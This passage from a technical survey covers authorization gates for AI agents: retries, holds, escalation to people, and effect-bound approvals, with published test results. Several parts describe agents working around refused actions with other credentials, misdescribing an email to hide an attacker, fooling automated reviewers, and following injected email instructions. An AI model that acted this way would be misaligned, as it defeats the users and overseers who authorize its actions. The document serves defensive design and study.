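The simplest remedy is to repeat the check. If failures are brief and independent, one retry of each failed check reduces the share of interrupted tasks from 22% to about 0.025%. A retry within the same second does little during a 43-minute outage, so the gate should wait longer between attempts and stop after a set number. If the result is still unknown after that, the action stays blocked, and a person may have to decide.

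Repeating a check is safe because it only reads information, but repeating an action may cause its effect twice. *Permission to Retry* (2026) tested this in agent workflows. Agents that retried under a saved authorization reported success in 27 test histories, but only 15 of these had completed correctly. The other 12 had exceeded the permitted number of effects. Rechecking authorization before each retry prevented new requests after a revocation. But six retries that were still authorized duplicated an effect, because the authorization check doesn't show whether the first attempt worked.

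Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of any request whose outcome is unknown and the authorization behind it. Suppose the bug-fix agent is authorized to publish one release, and the connection drops after it sends the request to the deployment server. The gate should treat that authorization as possibly used until the server confirms what happened. Revoking it at that point would block a retry but wouldn't show whether the fix had already gone out.

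A second remedy is a *grace period*, during which the agent may continue on the last known answer, as it can with a stored credential snapshot. It needs limits:

- **The action must be reversible.** Isolated tests qualify, but publishing and reading confidential records don't.
- **The condition must have been true at the last check.** A grace period can bridge a gap in evidence, but it can't replace evidence that never existed, such as a missing link in a chain of delegation.
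- **The time must run from the last successful answer.** If each failed attempt restarted the clock, the grace period could last as long as the outage.
- **Any false answer must end it.**

An attacker who blocks the approval service then gains only a few minutes of reversible actions. The grace period can also greatly reduce the number of stopped tasks. If 48 of the 50 steps qualify and no outage outlasts the grace period, only two steps need fresh answers from all five services, and about 1% of tasks would stop.

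The gate must also avoid turning a brief outage into a lasting refusal. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that answers emails and handles requests. When the researchers disabled its rule store and then its state store, the system blocked the action each time, as intended. But an early version recorded every verdict, including blocks caused by an outage. The system identified repeated actions by type and target, regardless of run, so a stored block could also have stopped later attempts at the same action.

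The corrected design always stores a verdict but never stores a failure to reach one as a permanent denial, so a retry after the outage leads to a new evaluation. Grynets and colleagues tested this with one combination of workflow engine and cache, and others may behave differently. *Faramesh* could have a similar problem, since it treats evaluation failures as denials and lets systems reuse a decision while the action, policy and relevant state stay the same. If the recorded state doesn't include the outage, systems could keep reusing a saved denial after the outage ends.

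The audit log should still record the failure, with its cause and time, so that operators can find unreliable services and investigate suspicious outages. When the service recovers, the gate has to evaluate all five conditions again, not just the one that was unknown.

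## Blocking, holding and continuing with less authority

When a check returns false or unknown, the gate can block the request, which ends it, or hold it until a missing fact arrives or a deadline passes. The gate can also let the agent continue the task with less authority, on work that doesn't depend on the failed condition, or refer the decision to a person.

### A default response for each answer

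The right response depends on which condition failed and on whether anyone can undo the next action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) separates reversible effects, such as a deletion with a recovery period, from irreversible ones, such as an email or a money transfer. Some actions also trigger further changes in connected systems, and a gate should treat an action as irreversible if any of those changes is irreversible. It should treat reading a secret as irreversible too, because the agent can't unread it.

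The defaults below combine published designs, none of which contains them all. Revocation status is false when someone has withdrawn the grant or the credential.

| Predicate | Answer | Next action is reversible | Next action is irreversible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin authorization | False | Block the step and continue the requested work | Block the step and alert the principal | Only a new request can supply the missing authority |
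| | Unknown | Hold while the gate searches for the missing link | Hold and ask the principal | The record may be lost, or someone may have forged the request |
| Taint acceptability | False | Block, and offer a destination that accepts the data | Block until someone endorses or declassifies the data | The rules differ between destinations |
| | Unknown | Treat the data as untrusted and secret, and allow what that permits | Hold until a trusted source labels the data | A wrong guess could leak a secret or publish hostile code |
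| Credential validity | False | Block, and renew an expired token if the other checks pass | Block, and issue a new token for this action only | Renewal fixes an expired token but not a forged one |
| | Unknown | Continue briefly on a recent valid answer | Hold for a live answer | The fault may lie with the issuer's server |
| Policy currency | False | Evaluate the action again under the current rules | Plan the step again, then evaluate it | The new rules may still allow the action |
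| | Unknown | Continue briefly under the last known rules | Hold until the policy store responds | A stricter rule may exist |
| Revocation status | False | Block, and stop work that depends on the grant | Block, and make every sink refuse the grant | The principal has decided |
| | Unknown | Continue briefly if a recent check found the grant live | Hold for a live confirmation | An attacker may be blocking the withdrawal notice |

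"Briefly" means within the limits of a grace period.

If several checks fail, the strictest response should apply. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, give an order for this in their method for testing agents that act on someone's behalf:

$$\text{deny} \succ \text{escalate} \succ \text{hold} \succ \text{allow}.$$

As in Kleene's logic, a false answer therefore settles the matter even if another answer is unknown.

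Published designs handle missing evidence differently. Wang and colleagues' design holds an action if waiting could settle the question, and escalates it if someone has to make a judgement. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a model for authorizing chains of agents, denies the action by default. Both designs keep the action from running, but after a denial the agent has to make a new request, and it may not know that a later attempt could succeed.

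They also differ on what to do when one condition is false and another is unknown. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) sets out a decision rule that first checks whether all the necessary facts are available, and halts if any is missing. A transfer that exceeds its limit would therefore halt rather than fail if its risk score were also missing. The system would then spend time finding the score for a transfer it has to refuse anyway. Wang and colleagues' design avoids this by checking in a different order.

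### AARM's five outcomes

AARM is Errico's specification for systems that intercept agents' actions before they run. The compliance company Vanta donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance (Errico, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, 2026), whose *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* working group is now developing it. The specification defines five possible decisions. The examples are Errico's, except the one for "modify", which is an illustration added here.

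| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The rules permit the action and nothing in the session counts against it | Emailing a sales summary to the company's leaders, as the user asked |
| Deny | The action breaks a fixed limit or doesn't fit the user's request | Deleting the production database, or emailing customer data to an outsider |
| Modify | A rule replaces the action with a changed version | Publishing to five servers instead of forty |
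| Defer | The available information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory | Changing credentials outside the usual maintenance period |
| Step-up | The rules refuse the action by default, but the user seems to want it | Deleting records after the user asked the agent to clean up test data |

A deferred action waits for information, while step-up means asking a person to confirm. A deferred action can still go to a person if the information doesn't arrive. AARM tracks deferred actions and their order relative to other operations, so that a later step doesn't run as if the deferred one had already happened.

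A modified action is a new action, so the gate should check it from the beginning, including whether anyone approved it in that form. For example, if the gate reduces a release from forty servers to five, the maintainer's approval may cover only the full release.

AARM can also allow an action that the rules refuse by default, without asking anyone, if it rates the action as very likely to fit the user's request. One signal it uses is *semantic distance*, a numerical estimate of how far the action has moved in meaning from the original request. But an action can closely resemble the request and still lack permission. A safer gate would use such signals only to restrict an agent, and make exceptions only for an authenticated request from someone entitled to make it. In the test-data example, the user's own words can justify the deletion if the records belong to that user.

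The AARM specification is inconsistent about failing open. Its core requirements forbid any mode that bypasses policy evaluation, but its description of a version built into the agent's software lets operators choose whether tool calls continue when AARM is unavailable. Errico recommends failing closed in that version, and a continuation gate should require failing closed.

### What a hold has to record

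When an action is put on hold, someone has to know what it is waiting for and when the wait ends. Wang and colleagues require each hold to record the missing condition, the event that will wake the action, a deadline and a response if the deadline passes. The response can be to deny the action, escalate it or mark it as unresolved. An unresolved action stays blocked, so no action is allowed just because its deadline has passed.

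Suppose the bug-fix agent finishes its tests early, at a quarter past twelve. Every other condition holds, but the service that records reviewers' endorsements doesn't respond, so the gate can't establish whether anyone has endorsed the copied code. The hold might look like this:

| Part of the hold | Value |
|---|---|
| Missing condition | A reviewer has endorsed this exact package |
| Wake event | The endorsement service responds |
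| Deadline | Two o'clock |
| If the deadline passes | Ask the maintainer |

At 12:30, the maintainer withdraws permission to publish. At 12:45, the endorsement service recovers and confirms that a reviewer endorsed the package. A gate that checked only the missing endorsement would now publish the fix without the maintainer's permission.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why a held action needs a new decision when it wakes. If someone revokes a grant during a hold, the action must be denied, even if the missing evidence has arrived. Their design rechecks every condition against the current records. It also wakes held actions when a person makes a relevant decision, so the withdrawal itself could end the hold at half past twelve. The full check at a quarter to one is still necessary in case the gate missed the withdrawal notice.

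In this design, an action reserves money or other shared resources only after every check passes, so a long hold doesn't tie up a budget. But if another action spends the money in the meantime, the first action goes back on hold and needs another full check.

Wang and colleagues released test cases and a small program that check some of these rules, but not a complete working system. No one has yet measured how often held actions wake, expire or end in denial.

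*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF by an individual, describes a mechanism that freezes every change in a session while a person's decision is pending. This prevents the agent from reaching the same result by another route during the wait. It also stops unrelated work, so someone who can trigger escalations could keep an agent from working at all, which Sato lists as a denial-of-service risk. Holding one action instead of the whole session is more convenient, but it is safe only if the gate also holds dependent steps and any other action that would have the same effect.

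### From a halt back to a decision

Waiting may not be enough, because the missing evidence may be found only if someone looks for it. In Fernandez's *recovery loop*, a halt triggers a search for the evidence the gate lacks.

Fernandez's worked example is a transfer that depends on the account's status, the transaction limit and a risk indicator. Each fact has an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the example treats a fact as usable if its uncertainty is at most 0.2. With the risk indicator at 0.1 and everything else in order, the transfer runs. At 0.35, it halts, and the loop begins:

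1. The system identifies the smallest set of facts that prevents a decision. Here that is the risk indicator.
2. A monitoring component directs the search towards that gap.
3. The system gathers more information or reduces the scope of the action. If neither works, it may return to its last consistent state.
4. It evaluates the authority for the action again.
5. If the result is now true or false, the halt ends. Otherwise, the action stays halted or goes to a person.

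Just before a permitted action runs, the system checks once more for changes and halts again if it finds any.

Fernandez proves that an action will eventually leave the halt, assuming that the missing facts become available, the evaluation finishes in finite time, and the facts stay stable long enough for it to finish. Fernandez describes this as execution resuming, but the formal statement guarantees only that the system will reach a decision, which may be a denial. If the risk indicator arrives and shows that the recipient's account is fraudulent, for example, the correct decision is to deny the transfer.

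The assumptions may fail in practice. If a fact never becomes available, the action can stay halted forever, because the published program for the loop has no deadline. If facts change quickly, the action may alternate between ready and halted. A real gate would need a deadline and a response for when it expires, as in Wang and colleagues' design.

The uncertainty threshold is also harder to use than the example suggests, because Fernandez doesn't explain how to measure uncertainty. A threshold of 0.2 still accepts some uncertainty, even though Fernandez criticizes systems that accept a bounded amount of risk. Yes-or-no facts with a maximum age, such as "the approval service confirmed this grant within the last ten seconds", are easier to check and audit.

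### Replacing a blocked action

When an agent gets another chance at a blocked action, the old request may still be waiting in a queue with its old approval attached. *HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that never reactivates a blocked action, so the agent has to submit a new one.

HALO deals with responses that contain several parts. In the researchers' example, an agent controlling a drone returns a notice to the operator, a sensor report, a flight command, and a status message that the system should send only after the flight command. Then the map changes and the planned route is no longer valid. HALO removes parts in two steps:

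1. It removes every part that the current facts no longer support. Here that is the flight command.
2. It removes any part whose prerequisite is gone, and repeats this until nothing changes. The status message goes, while the notice and the sensor report stay.

When HALO blocks a flight command that can be corrected with new information, it creates a *localized obligation*. This is a record of the reason for the block, the facts that need updating, how the agent may recover, and which part of the response a new command may replace. The record does not give the agent permission to act. A replacement command needs current evidence, a new single-use authorization and an unused sequence number, and it must then pass every check, including a final one immediately before it is sent.

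The same rules would suit the bug-fix agent. Suppose it has prepared the release, a test report and an announcement that the fix is live. If the maintainer withdraws permission, the release and the announcement should be cancelled, but the test report is still useful. If the maintainer later changes their mind, the agent has to submit a new release, and the old one can't be published.

Park and colleagues tested HALO in a drone simulator alongside versions with one mechanism missing.

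| Approach | Valid parts kept | Outdated flight commands sent | Parts kept without their prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole response | 40 of 240 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
| Check each part separately | 240 of 240 | 0 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Check only once, when the response arrives | 240 of 240 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
| HALO | 240 of 240 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 |

The researchers chose conditions that exposed the lack of each mechanism, so the extreme figures are unsurprising. The figures do show that the mechanisms address different failures. For example, a gate that rechecks actions perfectly could still let the bug-fix agent announce a release that never happened.

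A separate test covered 48 recovery attempts. In 36, the new action passed the full set of checks and could run. The other 12, in which HALO was supposed to allow no recovery, ended without any authority. HALO also rejected five attempts to reuse an old authorization and one replacement outside the permitted scope. On a small physical drone, it withheld an outdated forward movement in all ten runs, kept sending the range report, and then accepted a new plan to move back and land.

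HALO relies on people to define the rules and on the agent to declare which parts depend on others. The system rejects a declaration that breaks the rules, but it can't find a dependency that is missing from both the rules and the agent's declaration.

HALO is stricter than a hold, which can release the original action after a full check. A hold is simpler when the request is unchanged and waiting for one fact. Replacing the action is better after a denial, or whenever the facts behind it have changed, because the agent then has to plan from the current situation.

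### Continuing with less authority

One failed condition rarely affects every action in a task. If the bug-fix agent can't publish, it may still be able to do other useful work:

| What failed at the publishing step | Work that may continue |
|---|---|
| Origin: only the outsider asked to switch off the login limit | Build and test a release without that change |
| Taint: nobody has endorsed the copied code | Run isolated tests and prepare the code for review |
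| Credential: the deployment token has expired | Edit and test with credentials that still work |
| Policy: the release now needs a second reviewer | Prepare a summary for the reviewer |
| Revocation: the maintainer withdrew permission to publish | Edit and test, if that permission still stands |

The last row depends on what the maintainer withdrew. If the whole grant is gone, no work under it should continue.

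A narrower action needs its own complete authorization, even if it seems less risky than the original. Permission to publish to production doesn't imply permission to publish to a staging server, which may have a different owner and different users. A release without the login change is a different package, so the earlier test results and endorsement don't apply to it. In Fernandez's design, if the result is partial authority, the system reduces the action's scope and evaluates the action again. However, the design's decision rule has only three outcomes (execute, deny and halt), and the published program has no step for choosing a smaller action. A designer would have to specify the permitted alternatives in advance.

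Wang and colleagues' travel example shows how a grant can do this. A traveller allows an agent to compare flights, place reversible holds on seats and rebook automatically within a limit on extra cost. The agent needs new approval for an expensive, nonrefundable ticket. If a flight is cancelled while the traveller is asleep, the agent can hold a seat and wait. The original grant permits holds separately, so the agent doesn't need to treat the hold as a small part of a purchase.

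Withdrawing authority doesn't remove commitments the agent has already made. If the traveller revokes the grant, the airline may still be holding the seat, and someone may have to release it. Wang and colleagues treat a compensating step like this as a new action that needs its own permission. If the gate stops the bug-fix release after ten of forty servers, restoring the old version may be the safest next step, but it also changes production, so it needs permission too. A grant for a release should therefore state whether the agent may undo it.

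### Agent-ZTA's read-and-write example

Khan and Syed's Agent-ZTA reduces an agent's authority when something goes wrong elsewhere in its delegation chain. In their example, a user delegates a task to agent A, A passes work to agent B, and B passes part of that work to agent C. Agent C may read and write one resource.

In simplified notation, the permissions that C can use now are

$$E = D \cap M \cap K.$$

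$D$ is everything the delegation allows, $M$ is what the current security mode allows for this branch of the work, and $K$ is what the policy allows given the condition of the relevant agents. As with Zhang and Zhang's ceiling, C's authority can return after a problem ends but can never exceed $D$.

The example assumes a policy under which A's condition matters for writing but not for reading.

| Situation | Effect on C |
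|---|---|
| Every agent is in normal condition | C may read and write |
| A trusted monitor reports that A's security has deteriorated | C may read but not write |
| The record of A's condition is missing or too old | The system denies writing |
| C takes in untrusted content, and the policy puts this branch in "jail" mode | C may not write on this branch, but other branches continue |
| An agent outside this chain has a problem | C's permissions don't change |
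| The original delegation never included writing | C may not write, whatever condition the agents are in |

C's credential stays valid throughout, so a service that checked only C and its token would keep letting C write after the problem at A.

The model has a *restricted* mode and a *jail* mode, which is the strictest. A jailed branch might be allowed to read approved diagnostic files but not to write, publish to the network or delegate work. The mode changes only the authorization system's decisions, so if C's program can still reach the network directly, a separate sandbox has to contain it.

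Khan and Syed derived these results from their rules and didn't measure them in a running system. The example also assumes that reading is safe while A is in trouble. If an attacker controls A, and C sends its results back up the chain, reading could leak the resource's contents. A policy for confidential data should block reads too, or prevent the results from reaching A.

### When the remaining permissions are still dangerous

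Removing a forbidden action doesn't help if the agent can combine permitted ones to get the same result. Errico gives the example of an agent that may read a customer database and email business partners. Each action is allowed on its own, but together they can send customers' personal data to an outsider. A gate that blocked only a tool for exporting customer lists would do little to prevent this.

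The bug-fix agent could create a similar problem if the gate blocks it from publishing but still lets it edit the file that specifies which package the production servers install. The servers might then fetch the blocked package on their own.

One way to state the condition for safe narrowing is

$$\text{Reach}(h, S) \cap F = \varnothing,$$

where $h$ is what the agent has already done and read, $S$ is the set of actions it may still take, $F$ is the set of forbidden effects, and $\text{Reach}(h,S)$ contains every effect the agent could cause with those actions. The history matters because an agent that has already read the customer data needs only the email tool to leak it.

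A gate can only approximate this set for an agent with general tools, such as a command line. It can do so by tracking labels on data and by removing every outbound tool once the agent holds a secret, as Silverlock's Trust Ratchet does. Errico's rules depend on the session's history for the same reason. For example, one denies any email to an outside address after the agent has read personal data.

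If the gate can't rule out a dangerous combination, it should hold the whole phase. Narrowing the agent's permissions is also a poor choice when an attacker may control the agent, since the attacker will look for ways to misuse the remaining permissions. In that case, the operator should suspend the agent and start any remaining work in a new session with a new grant.

### What agents do after a refusal

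A refusal is more useful if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish. Santos-Grueiro measured this in tests of commit-time authorization, in which an approval or another condition changed partway through a task. Each model had 108 such runs with the full check in place. In 66, the change removed the authority without a replacement, so the agent had to stop. In the other 42, the agent could make an authorized recovery by updating an outdated fact, finishing a prerequisite or correcting a mismatch between the request and the approval.

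| Model | Authorized recoveries out of 42 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 |

Fable's 42 runs include 13 that its provider's safety filter refused. Sonnet's low figure shows that a capable model can leave recoverable work unfinished. This is safe, but a person may have to restart the work.

The tests with LangChain, the agent framework, suggest that agents recover from a refusal more often when they read the current state before trying again. Where recovery was possible, Qwen repeated the same request and finished three of its five cases. The other four models usually read the current state first, and each finished four or five of its six cases. In 20 further runs, those four models all read the state again after the refusal, then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

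Some refusals in these tests were avoidable. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read still invalidated the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models.

In the OpenHands coding tests, agents could recover in a different way, by publishing to a staging server instead of production. In 12 runs, the approval for a production release was withdrawn without notice, and the publishing service refused the release. GPT, Fable and Sonnet then published to staging in 11 of those runs and stopped in the other. None of the agents had checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, although their instructions named a command for doing so. When agents were notified of the withdrawal, they published to staging in all 12 runs with a notice.

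The instructions also told the agents to use staging if they lost production approval. The result therefore shows that these models can follow a planned and authorized fallback, but not that they would find a safe one themselves. Qwen and Gemma often failed to complete the task even when nothing changed, so their few releases are little evidence either way.

A refusal is more useful when it includes a reason and a permitted next step. For example, if CommitGate reports that evidence is missing, the agent can look for it, but if the evidence is outdated, the agent should read the current facts and plan again. Agents have looked for other ways to carry out a refused action, such as using a different credential, so operators need to monitor what an agent does after each refusal.

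## Escalating the decision to a person

An agent that is repeatedly refused may need a decision that only a person can make, such as a maintainer's approval of a release. Escalation passes that decision to a named person or role entitled to make it. It helps only when the agent lacks such a decision.

### Failures a person can cure

| Condition | What the right person can do | What no person can do |
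|---|---|---|
| Origin authorization | Request the step, or explain an ambiguous instruction | Lend authority they don't have |
| Taint acceptability | Review this exact data and endorse or declassify it | Make hostile code safe by approving it |
| Credential validity | Authorize a new credential | Make an expired token or a bad signature valid |
| Policy currency | Give an approval that the rules require | Know which rules an unreachable policy store holds |
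| Revocation status | Issue a new grant after a withdrawal | Know whether an unreachable server has recorded a withdrawal |

Suppose the approval service is down and the gate prompts the maintainer directly. If the maintainer replies "publish it", that reply can serve as a new grant, so the old grant's status no longer matters. But the maintainer can't know whether the security team has revoked the deployment token, so the gate still has to check that with a server.

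*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending unknown results to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing. In the paper's test with incomplete records, blocking every unknown result let an agent finish only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. A reviewer can help if the open question needs judgement, such as whether a file contains only the totals that the user agreed to share, but an unknown result caused by an outage needs a retry instead.

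### Choosing the approver

The failed condition determines whom to ask. Surapani and colleagues place the user and the organisation that runs the agent in separate layers of authority, because a user can request something that the organisation prohibits. In the bug-fix example, the maintainer can restore the permission to publish, and a qualified reviewer can endorse the copied code. Neither can waive the second-reviewer rule, which belongs to the security team.

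The gate also has to verify that the answer comes from that person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts two failures from a red-team study by Shapira and colleagues. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, not from the owner. In the other, someone changed their display name to match the owner's, and the agent gave them administrative access. The gate should therefore take the list of approvers and the means of reaching them from a record that the agent can't edit.

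If nobody answers, the action stays blocked. When the hold's deadline passes, the gate can send the request to someone else, but that person needs the same authority. For example, a senior manager with no authority over releases can't decide in the maintainer's place.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents, sets two more rules. The program must never answer its own request, and stopping the agent must withdraw every open request so that a late "yes" has no effect. Four of the five programs tested wait indefinitely for an answer.

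### What the request should contain

Many approval prompts give the approver very little information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. Even when a command is short, its effect may not be clear from the text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

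A request to the second reviewer in the bug-fix example could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | Publish the package with this fingerprint to all 40 production servers |
| Failed condition | Since noon, releases that touch login code need a second reviewer, and nobody has filled that role |
| Evidence | The changed code, the test results and the lines copied from the outsider's attachment |
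| If the reviewer refuses | The servers keep the old version, including the bug, and the agent keeps its test results |
| Time limit | Two o'clock |

The request should state what will happen if the approver refuses, because an approver who doesn't know may say yes for fear of breaking something. It should also state whether anyone can undo the action.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the contents matter. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send a file to that auditor, which looked harmless, but it had built the file from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request:

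| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and linked it to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from organizing it is uncertain, since the adjusted difference ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Organizing the information made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version.

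The reviewer may need more options than approve or reject. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, concludes that permission systems should distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. A reviewer who rejects a release package may accept a corrected one, or may want no release that day. If the agent can't tell which, it may return with a nearly identical request.

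### Approving the exact effect

Kodathala and colleagues set two requirements for an approval to add real protection against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The second requirement resembles a European rule for online payments, which ties a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee.

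Their reference design, ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway converts the call into a standard description of its effect and computes a fingerprint of that description.
2. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. The gateway builds an approval card from the stored description and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
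4. If the user agrees, the phone signs data that includes the fingerprint, using a key that the agent can't reach.
5. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, nothing runs.

The researchers compared nine arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the approver does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | The policy alone decides |
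| Chat confirmation | Replies "yes" in the agent's own channel | The agent may be able to answer |
| Agent-written card | Reads the agent's description on a separate device | The description may be false |
| Unbound approval | Approves a whole run or session | The agent can use it for another action |
| One-time code | Passes on a code | The code names no action |
| Payment summary | Signs the payee and amount | Other details stay hidden |
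| Trusted card on the agent's computer | Reads a card built from the call | An attacker may control the computer |
| ASU | Reads the trusted card on a phone and signs | The approver may believe the agent's explanation |
| ASU without the explanation | Does the same, but sees no text from the agent | The approver may still miss a detail |

Tying the approval to the effect stopped attacks made after the approval. In four such attacks, the agent changed the arguments, reused an old approval, extended a grant to a new recipient or redirected a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval wasn't tied to the effect, and never against ASU.

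The trusted card matters when the agent describes the action falsely. In one example, an agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies an attacker. The agent's description omits the attacker, but the card's title lists both recipients. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all of them approved the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card.

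Across 23 attack examples, those models caught 30% of attacks when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by that text, the rate would be about 2%.

A larger test used 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, with a simulated approver that compared what it was shown with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent-written card and 3% with ASU. When the approver accepted the agent's explanation instead, ASU did no better than the agent-written card, with an attack success rate of 54%. Removing the explanation reduced that rate to 5%.

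No people took part in these tests. The approvers were language models or programs with assumed error rates, such as a 20% chance of missing a changed name in an email address. The results on tying an approval to its effect are still fairly reliable, because they depend on what the gateway allows. The results on the card show what an attentive approver could catch, but not how often people would catch it.

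Using a phone instead of a trusted card on the agent's computer made no measurable difference. No attacker in the experiments could control that computer's display, so the experiments couldn't test the main reason for using a second device.

### An approval starts a new check

An approval creates a new grant rather than reversing the gate's earlier refusal, which was correct on the facts at the time. The gate then has to check all five conditions again with that grant in place, just as it does when a held action wakes. A second reviewer's approval therefore can't get the fix published if the maintainer has since withdrawn permission.

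Fresh evaluation also keeps approvers from exceeding their authority. In ASU, the policy can allow a call, deny it or require approval, and a denied call never reaches the approver. Permitting that call means changing the policy, which someone other than the approver may have to do.

The new grant should normally cover one action. ASU offers an "allow similar" option that fixes the recipient and limits the amount, the number of uses and the duration. Even with these limits, the option raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70% when the approver was simulated as careless, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

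### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, though possibly for reasons other than safety.

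Anthropic then tested attention in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

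In another experiment (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which exceeded what the user wanted. People who reviewed individual actions approved 40.3% of the excessive ones they saw.

Tired users also switch the prompts off. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of those the user had enabled automatic approval. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference because they may reflect fatigue. A gate that learned from such approvals could give the agent standing permission for actions the user approved without paying attention.

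### What automated approvers get wrong

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither those explanations nor hostile text on a web page can directly influence its decision.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the repository's history.

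OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer route, and after the other three it asks the user.

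The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled it into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its intentions could submit requests that look harmless. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, using the reviewer changes who answers a request but not the agent's sandbox limits.

A continuation gate can use such a reviewer to refuse actions or to judge whether an existing grant covers them. The reviewer shouldn't grant new authority unless a principal has delegated that decision to it. Otherwise, the agent could gain authority that no one gave it whenever the reviewer wrongly infers consent.

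### Asking fewer and better questions

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that asks for approval only when an agent needs more permission. A language model writes a policy for the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, the system applies a new policy $P'$ automatically when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

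Any change other than a narrowing of permissions counts as an expansion and needs approval, including swapping one permission for another. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old and new permissions, so an expansion can't pass as a narrowing even if the model has been misled.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The tasks include writing a digest of the latest messages in the inbox and sharing it with the user on Slack, so the agent needs an expansion of its permissions to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the system automatically restricts posts to that name. Another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Following it would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse. Both expansions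 come from text the agent has read, and the solver can't determine which one the user would want.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. The system reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% even when it approved every expansion automatically. Manual review reduced the rate to zero, but the researchers assumed a careful user who would reject malicious recipients.

Asking users to write all the rules in advance may work less well than asking them to review each action. In an initial sample of 94 people, Yan found that the share of excessive actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower with user-written rules than with review of each action. Progent spares users some of the work of writing rules by generating narrow ones for each task, though a person can still approve a bad expansion of those rules.

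Repeated refusals are another useful trigger for escalation. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process. This catches an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden result by different routes. The approval request should show the whole series of refused attempts, because the last one may look harmless by itself.

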